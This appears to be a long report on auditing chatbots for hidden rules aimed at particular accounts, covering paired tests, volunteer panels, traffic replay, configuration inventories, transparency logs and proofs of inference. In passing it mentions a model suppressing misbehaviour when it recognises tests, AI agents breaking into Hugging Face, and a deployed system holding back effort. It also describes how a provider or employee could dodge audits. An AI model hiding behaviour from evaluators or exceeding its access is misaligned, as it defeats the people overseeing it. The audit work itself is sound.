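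Changing one attribute at a time can miss a rule that requires two. If a rule applies only to journalists in Taiwan, neither a journalist in Ohio nor a teacher in Taiwan will activate it. But the auditor doesn't need to test every combination. Ten yes-or-no attributes give 1,024 possible profiles, yet six well-chosen ones contain every combination of values for any two attributes, so at least one of the six will meet any two-part condition built from those attributes. These six can still miss conditions with three or more parts. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* also points out that swapping names doesn't capture differences in how groups write or what they ask about.

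The number of runs grows quickly when the auditor is looking for a secret loyalty and knows neither the condition nor the principal. Testing 50 conditions with 200 possible principals, at 20 runs each, takes 200,000 runs. The number needed per combination depends on how often an auditing conversation sets off the loyalty when it has the right condition and principal. For two of Lamerton and Roger's three main models, the automated auditor Petri did this in 40% of its conversations. At that rate, six runs per combination give a 95% chance of seeing the loyalty, and the total falls to 60,000. If the rate were only 5%, 20 runs would miss it more than a third of the time, and the auditor can't know the rate beforehand.

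### Test accounts with a history

A short invented profile won't activate a change that depends on months of use, so some auditors build accounts with a conversation history. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) invented two people with about 83 personal attributes each, including health problems and finances. They generated conversations in which each person revealed these details while asking for ordinary help. They then used software to enter the conversations into ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika through their websites, because the APIs lack long-term memory. The details were plausible but unusual, so a chatbot that repeated one later had almost certainly remembered it.

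The work took about 400 hours of running time, spread over two months because free accounts have usage limits. The researchers had to log in by hand to get past CAPTCHAs and two-factor checks. They dropped Grok because its bot detection interfered with the software, and Mistral's chatbot because free users got only about 25 messages a day.

An auditor who uses such accounts in a paired test has to check that each account has stored the attribute she wants to test. The researchers found that after the same conversations, ChatGPT had stored 81% of the attributes and Claude only 31%. Asking the chatbots about each attribute was a better check than reading the memory page, which on average showed about 20% fewer attributes than they had stored. The auditor also needs a new account for each version of a profile, rather than one she wipes and reuses, because all five chatbots still revealed some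 personal details after the researchers had deleted everything and waited 48 hours.

Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test on the social network X in November 2024, described in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*. They created 80 accounts for each of 14 personas, 1,120 in all, and used GPT-4o to choose what each account liked and whom it followed. For each persona, 20 accounts served as a baseline, 20 displayed a different age, 20 a different gender and 20 a different location. All 80 followed the same instructions, so a consistent difference between the groups' feeds had to come from the displayed attribute. Each group needed more than one account because accounts' histories diverge by chance.

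The accounts were scheduled to browse for about 36,000 hours in total, in eight ten-minute sessions a day for 24 days. X also locked some accounts until the software answered a verification email. Changing the displayed attribute had almost no effect on average across all personas. But statistically significant effects within individual personas were about twice as common as expected by chance, and they went in different directions, so an auditor who looked only at the average would have missed them. Roughly half of these effects were presumably due to chance, so the auditor would need to repeat the test to learn which ones were real.

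*A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) warns that a copy of a chatbot tested through the programming interface probably won't match the original if the auditors don't know its system prompt. Auditors therefore can't rely on a copy to find hidden rules, since they can't copy a rule they don't know about. Test accounts in the real product can meet a condition such as "lives in Taiwan and writes about politics", but they won't trigger a rule that applies only to a list of real people's accounts.

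### Volunteers and the Instacart price test

Such a list can include real people. Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) describes a September 2025 test of whether the grocery delivery company Instacart showed different customers different prices. The think tank ran the test with Consumer Reports, the news organization More Perfect Union, and volunteer shoppers. Most of the volunteers joined a video call, selected the same store, and added the same 18 to 20 items to their carts at the same time. They then submitted screenshots and answered questions about themselves.

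The organizers received data from 437 people but could use only 193 submissions. Many of the others lacked items or showed the wrong size or store. Instacart offered 74% of the items at more than one price, and the highest price for those items averaged 13% above the lowest. Shoppers also fell into groups that saw identical prices for the whole basket. At a Target store in Saint Paul, nearly everyone belonged to one of seven such groups. Mistakes in the screenshots are very unlikely to have produced this pattern.

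One test took place in a single conference room and gave the same kind of result, so the shoppers' locations did not explain the price differences. Age, race, gender, income and past use of Instacart didn't significantly predict the prices either. This fits Instacart's statement that it assigned customers to price tests at random, though 193 people are too few to rule out small differences. In November, 88 volunteers checked two products at 15 retailers and found similar variation at four chains. Instacart said on December 22 that it was ending the program (Associated Press, *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay*, 2025).

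Instacart's price differences were easier to find than most targeted changes in a chatbot would be. A price is a single number that doesn't vary at random each time a customer looks, and every price group contained a sizable share of shoppers. The online tests averaged about 45 usable participants each. If Instacart had shown a price to only one customer in 100, a test of that size would have had a 36% chance of including anyone who saw it. Groundwork Collaborative counted a price group only if it had at least two members, and the chance of two or more participants seeing that price would have been 7%.

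A chatbot panel needs more preparation because participants' settings affect the answers. Wang, Ho and Koyejo used screenshots to guide ChatGPT users through their settings and had them confirm that memory was on. They also invited participants to paste in their memory log before asking the 13 test questions. These logs can help explain an odd answer, but people whose logs contain sensitive information may be the least willing to share them. Participants also choose whether to join, so some groups, such as heads of government, will be underrepresented.

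### Replaying real accounts inside the company

A company can test a model on conversations from real accounts without recruiting anyone. Williams and colleagues' method, which OpenAI calls deployment simulation, takes a random user message from recent ChatGPT traffic, keeps the conversation up to that point and has a new model write the next reply. An AI grader then checks the reply for misbehavior. When the researchers had another model distinguish tests from real use, it labeled about 5% of the replays as tests, close to the rate for real traffic, compared with 99% to 100% of standard evaluations. A behavior that the model suppresses during tests would therefore be more likely to appear in a replay.

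As published, the method can't connect a problem to particular accounts, because OpenAI removes account-linked identifiers first. That protects users' privacy but discards the information needed to find a change aimed at them. To find one, a company would have to keep each user's configuration with the request. It could then generate two replies under that configuration and two under the same configuration without the account's feature flags and added instructions. Both versions should include the user's memories, since otherwise ordinary personalization would account for most of the differences.

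To have a 95% chance of including one of 300 affected accounts among 100 million, the company would need to replay a relevant request from each of about a million random accounts. This would require four million replies, compared with the 1.3 million conversations Williams and colleagues analyzed. A large provider could afford this, and it could limit the intrusion by showing reviewers only the scores until an account stood out. But an employee who can add a hidden rule may also be able to exempt the affected accounts from the replay.

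Outsiders can replay public conversations instead. Williams and colleagues tried this with 100,000 WildChat conversations for each of three models. Their estimates of how often misbehavior occurs were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. OpenAI notes that conversations people chose to share may not represent sensitive uses. Replaying public conversations is a reasonable way to check a model's general behavior, but the data doesn't include users' account settings.

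### Probes spread over time

Any of these tests can miss a change that is active only part of the time. If a change lasts four hours, one probe at a random time that day has a 17% chance (4 in 24) of falling within it. With six random probes, the chance that at least one does is 67%, and reaching 95% takes 17 probes. If six probes were spaced four hours apart, one would always fall within the change, but a provider could learn the schedule. A good compromise is to divide the day into six equal blocks and probe at a random time in each. The chance that at least one probe falls within the change is then at least 75%, and 83% on average.

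If the change returns at the same hours every day, one probe a day at a random time has a 95% chance of falling within those hours at least once in 17 days. A probe at noon every day would do so either every time or never. Each probe has to be a complete paired test, with enough repeats to show a difference. With 20 requests per probe for each of two profiles, six probes a day require 240 requests.

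The two profiles should be tested at the same moment, as the Instacart shoppers were. Otherwise, the effect of a software update between the tests could be mistaken for an effect of the profiles.

### Testing many slices at once

An auditor who tests 1,000 unaffected slices at the 5% significance level will get about 50 false alarms. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. The auditor then tests each slice at the 0.005% level, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%. At this stricter level, detecting a fall from 80% to 40% takes about 60 requests per arm instead of 20, or 120,000 requests across all the slices.

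The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false alarms among the slices the auditor reports. She calculates a p-value for each of the 1,000 slices, which is the chance of a result at least that extreme if nothing had changed, and ranks them from smallest to largest. She then finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most k × q / 1,000, where q is the share of false alarms she will accept, and reports the first k slices. With q = 10%, a single affected slice is reported only if its p-value is 0.01% or less, but ten slices are all reported if each has a p-value of 0.1% or less. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) recommends this kind of control for flagging groups, on the grounds that a false flag does less harm than a false assurance that a group is treated well.

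*Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) recommends one test for screening, where the main danger is missing a problem, and another for formally certifying a violation, where the main danger is a false accusation. Both check whether a gap exceeds a tolerance chosen in advance, rather than whether it differs from zero. This makes sense for chatbots because, with enough data, almost any two groups of users will show some difference.

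An auditor can also use fewer requests by screening first and then confirming. Suppose the auditor tests all 1,000 slices at the 5% level with 27 requests per arm, then retests the 50 or so that stand out at the 0.1% level with 53 new requests per arm. This takes about 59,000 requests, half as many as the Bonferroni correction requires, with about the same 80% chance of catching a real fall from 80% to 40%. The second test needs new requests because the slices that looked worst in the first test did so partly by chance.

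*Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) measured how much a second, confirming sample reduces false findings, using simulated audits in which no group had a truly higher error rate. In one set-up, the paper's own method reported at least one false pattern in 23% of audits before the second sample and 8.5% after it. With Benjamini–Hochberg, the rates were 4.6% and 1.4%. But the audits used only 115 to 160 questions, and at that size the paper's method confirmed a real gap of 5 to 15 percentage points less than 10% of the time. The gap had to be 36 to 47 points for the method to have an 80% chance of confirming it. A small audit that confirms no gap is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

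### Finding a slice that nobody has named

So far the auditor has had a list of slices to test. An auditor without a list has many more possibilities to consider, because thirty yes-or-no facts about each user allow more than a billion different profiles.

*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives an example of a slice that the usual checks miss. A classifier approves all black men and white women and rejects all black women and white men. If the four groups are equal in size, it approves half of each race and half of each gender, so it looks fair when checked by race or by gender alone.

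The main difficulty is searching through such combinations, rather than collecting enough data for every one, since the amount of data needed grows only in proportion to the number of attributes. Kearns and colleagues prove that this search is equivalent to a known problem called weak agnostic learning, which is to find a rule that predicts outcomes a little better than chance whenever some simple rule predicts them well enough. The two problems are connected because, if a rule based on users' attributes can partly predict who gets approved, the people it picks out are a group that the classifier treats differently. Computer scientists have strong reasons to believe that no efficient method solves this problem in every case, even when the groups are simple combinations such as "female and over 60".

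That is a worst-case result, and ordinary learning methods often succeed in practice. Kearns and colleagues used simple regression to search a real dataset with 18 protected attributes. For narrow changes, the size of the slice is a bigger problem. Their definition of unfairness multiplies a group's share of the population by its gap, as in the dilution formula, and counts only products above a threshold. With a threshold of one percentage point, a slice with 0.03% of the population would pass even if the classifier reversed every decision in it. They allow this on purpose, because no realistic sample is large enough for reliable estimates of arbitrarily small groups.

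Engineers have built tools that look for subsets of data on which a model does badly. *BehaviorBox* (2025) explains that early tools relied on recorded categories, so they worked only if someone had recorded the right ones. *BehaviorBox* looks for kinds of text on which two models differ, so no one has to decide what counts as an error in open-ended writing. An auditor could compare a chatbot's answers from two different months in the same way.

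*Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) adds a person who confirms whether a suggested example belongs to the slice. In tests on online comments, the best method recognized one slice with 86% accuracy after the person had labeled 250 of about 12,500 examples. Comments about women or Christians took only a few hundred labels to recognize because the comments in each slice share vocabulary. For some slices based on readers' reactions, such as sadness, recognition barely improved with fewer than 1,000 labels. A tool that reads only the text could not recognize a slice of users who write like everyone else, so the data would have to include facts about the account.

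These tools also tend to find patterns whether or not they matter. Repantis and colleagues ran one tool, SliceLine, on samples from two public benchmarks, and it found groups with high error rates. Their own check, which tested a fixed list of properties, confirmed no patterns in either sample.

### A worked plan for a change aimed at 300 accounts

Suppose a chatbot has 100 million accounts, and an employee has secretly added a rule for 300 of them, all belonging to people who buy equipment for French public bodies. The rule makes the chatbot recommend a certain brand of router first 80% of the time, up from 20%. An outside auditor suspects that someone might try to influence public purchasing, but she doesn't know the product, the brand or the accounts. About 20,000 such buyers use the chatbot, so the rule affects about 1.5% of them.

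1. She recruits about 450 buyers at random from the 20,000. If the share of usable results is the same as in the Instacart test, she ends up with about 200 accounts, three of them affected on average.
2. A browser extension asks each account about ten products, five times each, during the same hour. This takes 10,000 requests. For simplicity, suppose that each product has five equally popular brands.
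3. She flags an account and product if at least four of the five answers recommend the same brand first. Chance alone produces about 67 flags among the 2,000 combinations. An affected account has a 74% chance of a flag for routers.
4. She asks each flagged question 20 more times and keeps the flag only if the same brand comes first at least 12 times. The chance that even one of the 67 false flags survives is under 1%, while a real one survives 99% of the time.
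5. She looks for innocent explanations. A buyer who already owns that brand may get it recommended because the chatbot remembers this, so she repeats the question with memory off and from a new account, and asks to see the buyer's memories and custom instructions.

The plan takes about 11,300 requests, plus the checks in the last step, and has an 89% chance of finding at least one affected account. If the preference persists with memory off but doesn't appear in new accounts, something tied to the buyer's account is probably causing it. That could still be an ordinary A/B test, and the answers alone can't show whether it is.

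The 89% depends heavily on the assumptions. The table shows what happens when one of them changes.

| Change to the scenario | Chance that the plan finds it |
|---|---|
| None | 89% |
| The rule is active for only four hours a day | About 15% |
| The rule raises the brand's share to 40% instead of 80% | About 1.5% |
| The 300 accounts are scattered at random among the 100 million | Less than 0.1% |
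| The rule concerns a product that isn't among the ten | 0% |

The auditor can close some of these gaps by spending more. Running six sessions four hours apart would address the rule that applies only part of the time, at about six times the cost. More repeats would reveal a weaker preference. If the targets are scattered, only a replay inside the company could cover enough accounts.

More requests won't help if the provider detects the browser extension and suspends the rule while the extension is running. The plan also needs some of the targeted users to take part. A ministry may forbid its buyers to install the extension, and if all 300 targeted accounts belong to that ministry, volunteers from everywhere else will get normal answers.

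## Checking the configuration instead of the answers

An auditor who can read a provider's rules doesn't have to trigger them. If an employee has written a rule for 300 accounts at one ministry, the text of that rule is in a file or database even if nobody at the ministry joins a test. A narrow rule is also as easy to read as one that affects everyone, so it doesn't matter that its effect would be lost in an average. The auditor still has to get access, and then to know whether the provider has shown her everything.

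### What outside queries can't reach

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, compare testing an AI system from outside to judging a program without reading its source code. An outsider can't examine a filter separately from the model behind it, and a developer who knows the test questions can correct those answers and leave the flaw in place. They recommend access to the model's weights and also "outside-the-box" access to information such as source code, deployment details and internal test results. For a conditional rule, outside-the-box access matters more, because the rule isn't in the weights.

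*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any audit needs at least black-box access, partly because the answers are sure to reflect how the system behaves in practice. That assurance fails if the provider recognizes the tester, as Volkswagen's software recognized emissions tests. But documents can be out of date or false, so an auditor should keep sending test requests even after seeing the code.

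Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much access to a model's internal activity helps an auditor. They trained small neural networks as auditors and varied their size, number of queries and level of access. More queries and a larger auditor helped more than access did in estimating the gap between a model's decisions about two groups. Access was decisive for catching a developer who had reported the model's response to a different input.

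They describe these resources as partly exchangeable, so more data can sometimes make up for less access. They didn't test access to code or logs, but for a conditional rule, a little access would replace a very large amount of data. If the rule applies to 0.03% of requests, an auditor needs about 10,000 random requests to be fairly sure of triggering it at least once, while someone with the list of rules has to read only one line.

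Few auditors get that kind of access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes outside access to source code and internal results as highly limited, and says developers decide who gets any access. After OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in 2026, the only external investigation was by three researchers who worked at OpenAI's offices for six days, according to Goyal and colleagues. They had seven questions agreed in advance, they couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. An investigation on those terms would be unlikely to find a rule that nobody already suspected.

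### An inventory of everything that can change an answer

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. None published enough for an outsider to verify that the system it serves is the one it evaluated. All nine use dated or numbered model names, but a company can change the software around a model without changing its name. Abraham and Bucknall list system prompts, classifiers, retrieval, tool access, routing and computing budgets among the possible changes.

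An inventory would have to cover all of these, as well as every feature flag and every process that writes to the memory store. Each entry needs an author, an approver, a scope and an expiry date. The table shows part of an invented inventory alongside what an auditor might find on the servers.

| Setting | When it applies | Author and approver | Expires | On the servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New memory system | 10% of paid accounts in France | Memory team; head of product | March 1 | As listed |
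| Send risky cybersecurity requests to a weaker model | Classifier score above 0.9 | Safety team; head of safety | Review in June | The cutoff is 0.7 |
| Shorter answers during a busy period | December 20 to 31 | One engineer; team leader | January 2 | Still loaded in February |
| Recommend one router brand first | 300 named accounts | Not in the inventory | Not in the inventory | Loaded everywhere |

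The last row is the rule from the earlier worked plan. Its author wouldn't have listed it, so reading the inventory alone would not reveal it. The auditor has to make a comparison:

1. The provider gives her the inventory with a cryptographic hash of every listed file. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters a single character, so the provider can't quietly edit the files afterwards.
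2. At a time she chooses, she collects hashes of what the servers have actually loaded, including prompt templates, flag values, routing tables, account lists and any extra weights. Looking only at the company's code archive would miss anything an employee had added directly to the servers.
3. She matches the two lists. Anything loaded but not listed needs an explanation, as does anything that has expired.
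4. She searches the code for every place where it reads a user's identity, location or history, or the time of day, and checks that an inventory entry accounts for it.
5. For a sample of real requests, she compares the settings that took effect with those the inventory predicts.

If an unlisted file is on 1% of the servers, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one with the file. Hash matching is automatic, so an inspector could check every server, and keep checking in case someone removes the file before an inspection.

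This method would have worked well against Greyball, since a flag that applies to 17 hand-picked accounts in one city is easy to spot in a list. It would have been less effective against Volkswagen, whose condition was part of the ordinary engine software and took specialists to find. The inventory can also record a hash of each weight file the servers load, but nobody can tell from a hash whether a model was trained to behave differently under certain conditions.

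### How a public log exposes a provider that shows people different versions

An auditor can check the configuration only during a visit. A public log could let users' own software check it continuously. Engineers have used such logs for years to protect web browsing.

When a browser connects to a bank's site, the site presents a certificate from a certificate authority, a company that browsers trust to vouch for sites' encryption keys. A dishonest or hacked authority could issue a false certificate, and an attacker could show it to just one victim. Certificate Transparency makes this risky by recording certificates in public logs, where the bank can look for any it never requested. The same method would work for a chatbot's configuration.

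1. Before using a new configuration, the provider adds its hash to the log. The log combines the hashes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on until one hash remains, called the root. The structure is a Merkle tree. The log's operator signs the root and the number of entries.
2. When a user sends a request, her app gets the hash of the configuration that will handle it and a short proof that this hash is in the log. For a log with a million entries, the proof consists of about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. If the proof fails, the app doesn't send the request.
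3. Researchers download the whole log and look for unexpected entries. To read the configurations as well as count them, they need the files behind the hashes.
4. Each time the log grows, its operator proves that the new root contains all the old entries in their old order. A provider therefore can't remove an entry after using it.

A provider could still keep a second log for the woman in Lyon, containing an extra configuration, and show everyone else the ordinary one. Each log would pass these checks on its own. But the two would have different roots, and as soon as her app compared its root with anyone else's, they would have two conflicting statements signed by the operator. The provider would also have to keep her on the false log permanently, because it could never prove that one log was an extension of the other.

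So the method depends on people comparing roots, which engineers call gossip. *Gossiping in CT* (Nordberg, Gillmor and Ritter, 2018) proposed three ways to do this, one of which has browsers report to an auditor they trust. *Think Global, Act Local* (Meiklejohn, Kalinnikov and colleagues, 2020) concluded that the few existing gossip protocols were unsuited to near-term use. Alternatively, several independent organizations could countersign each root, and apps could refuse any root that lacks their signatures. Deceiving one user would then also require the cooperation of those organizations.

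Key transparency applies these logs to messaging apps. The app's operator keeps a directory of users' encryption keys and could eavesdrop on someone by giving her friends a false key for her. The log commits the operator to one directory. Each user's app checks her own entry, and her friends' apps check that they received the same entry. This is closer to a chatbot's situation because the entries legitimately differ between users and aren't all public.

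However, a log contains only what the provider puts in it, so other evidence has to show that the server is running the logged configuration.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a system, introduced in 2024, for AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. Security chips in Apple's servers compute a hash of the software that each server runs. The phone encrypts a request only to servers whose hashes match an entry in a public append-only log, so a server with unlisted software can't read it. The servers have no remote shell, which administrators normally use to log in and make changes, and they can't load additional code while running.

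One of Apple's requirements is "non-targetability", which means an attacker shouldn't be able to go after the data of chosen users without attempting a broad compromise of the whole system, which others would probably notice. The phone leaves identifying information out of the part of the request that routing systems can read. A single-use credential proves that the request is valid without linking it to a person, and a relay run by another company hides the phone's network address. The load balancer, which suggests servers for each request, therefore can't direct a particular user to a tampered server.

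Apple designed these measures to stop data theft, but they would also obstruct most targeted changes. A rule for 300 named accounts would fail because it would have no account names to match. A rule could still respond to the content of a request, such as a mention of a French ministry, but it would have to be in the weights or in software that outsiders can inspect. Apple promises to publish each software image within 90 days of logging it, or when the relevant updates are available, if sooner. A rule might therefore run for up to three months before anyone outside Apple could read it, though its log entry would remain.

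In 2026, Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to NVIDIA chips in Google's data centers. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, an append-only ledger lists all the hardware, and security chips from at least two independent vendors must confirm the software for the parts most useful to a data thief. Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections during a summer preview. Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp and Google's Private AI Compute, both announced in 2025, also rely on hardware that attests to its software.

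flyingpenguin's *Apple WWDC Announces Privacy Leap Off a Cliff* objects that without reproducible builds, which let anyone compile the source code and get an identical program, outsiders can't confirm that the published source is what runs. This is right about the source code. Researchers can still examine the compiled programs, which do have to match the log, but that is slow work, and a small conditional rule is easier to miss in a compiled program.

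### What cryptographic proofs of inference can establish

Hardware attestation requires trust in the chips' makers. A proof of inference relies on mathematics instead. The provider publishes a commitment, a value that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. It can then prove that the committed model produced a given answer, and anyone can check the proof without having the weights.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a prototype that could reveal when a routing service substitutes a cheaper model or an attacker alters the text on its way to the user. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports its performance on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion parameters. One H100 graphics processor can prove about 110 tokens per second. The proof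 for a request of 1,024 tokens is 18.78 megabytes, and checking it takes about 17 seconds. Proving takes about 72 times as much processor time as ordinary serving, and 94 times as much under the heaviest load tested.

By default, a FlashProve proof covers one token, according to Solberg (2026) in *Sable*. An optional setting checks every token to a looser standard. FlashProve doesn't check the random choice of words. A reply with its end cut off also passes as a complete shorter reply, so a filter that removed the last paragraph of an answer would go unnoticed.

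Solberg's own system, Sable, covers the whole reply, including the random choices and the stopping point. A proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as the computation and costs 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens to a 32-billion-parameter model. But the provider has to serve a version of the model that uses only whole-number arithmetic, whose top choice of token matched the original's 86.3% of the time. The proofs also leak enough information about the weights to reveal them after about 20,000 proofs, so Sable suits only open models. For those, *DiFR* offers a much cheaper check that replays a request on a trusted copy of the model, at no extra cost to the provider.

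Few companies would multiply their computing costs by 40 for every request, but at Sable's price an auditor could have 10,000 random requests proved for about $640. Some researchers have designed systems around such spot checks:

- In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), the provider commits to the whole computation before learning which layers of the model it must prove.
- In *IMMACULATE* (2026), it records about a kilobyte per token while answering, and later proves randomly chosen requests.

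Checking random requests brings back the hit formula, but a user who can demand a proof for one suspicious answer avoids this problem.

A proof that the provider used the committed weights does not reveal an instruction in the system prompt, because the committed model did produce that answer from that prompt. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) therefore also commits the provider to its hidden prompts and sampling rule, so the proof fails if the provider swaps the system prompt. Because the prompt stays secret, a conditional rule that was in it from the time of the commitment would still pass. The provider could also give one customer a different commitment, unless a public log lists the valid ones.

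At its default settings, Song's system also lets a provider replace just under half of the generated tokens in every response and still pass. Lowering the limit to 10% makes proofs take about 6.6 times as much computation, and would still allow a changed brand name, which affects perhaps 1% of a 300-token answer. In the largest test of the newest version's full proof on a single small model, the proof took 450 seconds of processor time for a network with 0.6 billion parameters.

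Most of these methods need the provider's help. *From Models to Services* (2026) surveys defenses for checking that a provider serves the right model honestly, and model equality testing is the only one a customer can run alone. But providers have a reason to help. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a research meeting, points out that proving which version is running also protects developers against tampering by their own staff.

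### Memory makes identical configuration the wrong test

Apple's servers delete a user's data after each response, so any personal context has to arrive with the request. ChatGPT stores memories on its servers, so it has to identify the user to load the right ones. The model is supposed to receive different inputs for users with different memories, so a check that every user has the same configuration would flag nearly everyone.

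A better test is whether the same published rules produced every user's input. The provider would log the program that writes memories, the method for selecting them and the instructions for using them. The log would leave out the memories themselves, so it would reveal almost nothing about users. It would show, for example, whether the provider had switched some accounts to instructions that make heavier use of memory. The test would miss a memory that someone had planted in the store, because the software would treat it as ordinary data.

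The provider could close much of that gap by recording which process wrote each entry and committing to a hash of each account's store, as key transparency does with encryption keys. The user's app could then detect a change that no listed process had made. But short entries are easy to guess from their hashes. Someone could hash "has diabetes" and look for a match, so the software has to add a long random number to each entry before hashing it. Even then, the times of the updates would show when an account was active.

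Alternatively, the provider could let each user see everything it adds to her prompt. She knows better than any auditor whether she ever expressed a preference for a router. The memory pages and source lists that users have now are incomplete. A full view would also have shown Illingworth the forgotten rule about peer-reviewed work. Most people would rarely read the added text, but a user who got a suspicious answer could, and so could the volunteers in an outside audit.

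The full view poses a greater privacy risk. Anyone who got into the account, such as an abusive partner, could read the assistant's health notes and psychological guesses in one place. Connected email would expose other people's messages too. If the provider kept the complete input for every request so that users could look at it later, it would also create a large new store of private information that thieves could steal or courts could demand. A short retention period would reduce this risk but leave less time to investigate an old answer.

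These two approaches work best together. The provider could divide each input into labeled pieces and return a hash of the whole with the answer. The user could open the pieces that concern her, her app could match the standard instructions to the public log, and an auditor could read any confidential pieces. Any piece outside these three categories would need an explanation. This covers only text, so checking steering vectors, routing and output filters would still require the inventory or attested software.

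### Pledges, and safeguards that need secrecy

Most of this machinery doesn't exist for chatbots yet, but Forethought proposes steps that companies could take sooner. They could pledge not to use undisclosed, conditionally applied interventions that degrade or alter answers. They could also write a "system spec" describing how the whole product behaves, or declare that their existing model spec applies to every deployment. Forethought's reason is that Anthropic's constitution for Claude already ruled out deceptively holding back effort, yet the silent safeguard in Fable 5 made the deployed system do that.

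Read literally, the pledge would forbid many ordinary A/B tests, since testing a friendlier tone on 5% of accounts changes the answers for only those accounts. A company could solve this by prominently publishing a list of its current experiments and the share of users in each.

Forethought argues that once a company has made such a pledge, it should be reasonable for employees to blow the whistle on breaches, just as it would be for breaches of the model spec. A published pledge gives employees a specific commitment to cite, but contracts or laws would have to protect their jobs. Employees also have to know about a breach. An inventory open to all engineers would help, because many people could then see a rule that one person added alone. Forethought calls the protection from pledges "rather weak" and expects outside verification to replace them.

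The main objection to disclosure, which Anthropic raised over Fable 5, is that secrecy makes some safeguards harder to evade. This is a good reason to hide the exact conditions that trigger a safeguard, but a weaker reason to hide its existence. A company can disclose that it uses a classifier for biological weapons, what happens to flagged requests, and what share of traffic is affected, without publishing the cutoff for flagging.

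If even the existence of a rule is sensitive, the company could put a sealed entry in the public log, containing only a hash and an expiry date. The public would then know how many secret rules there were. The company would show the rule itself to an auditor, who would confirm that it does what the company says and doesn't single out people for improper reasons. When the entry expired, the company would publish the rule's text, and anyone could check it against the hash.

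Casper and colleagues describe ways to keep such an audit confidential. Auditors can work on the company's premises, as more than 300 International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do at nuclear sites, or run tests through an interface that never releases the model's weights. Contracts can include penalties for leaks, and US law already restricts conflicts of interest among financial auditors. They add that employees may be a greater risk to trade secrets than auditors, since AI companies regularly hire each other's staff.

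With confidential disclosure, users still cannot report false alarms, so the auditor should review a random sample of affected requests and publish the rate of false alarms, though this means reading some people's conversations. She also needs the power to choose what to examine, which the investigators at OpenAI's offices lacked.

A government might order a company to change some answers and forbid it from telling anyone, even the auditor. In a system like Apple's, users' devices would reject the altered software unless the company logged it, and the log would then contain an entry that the auditor had never opened.
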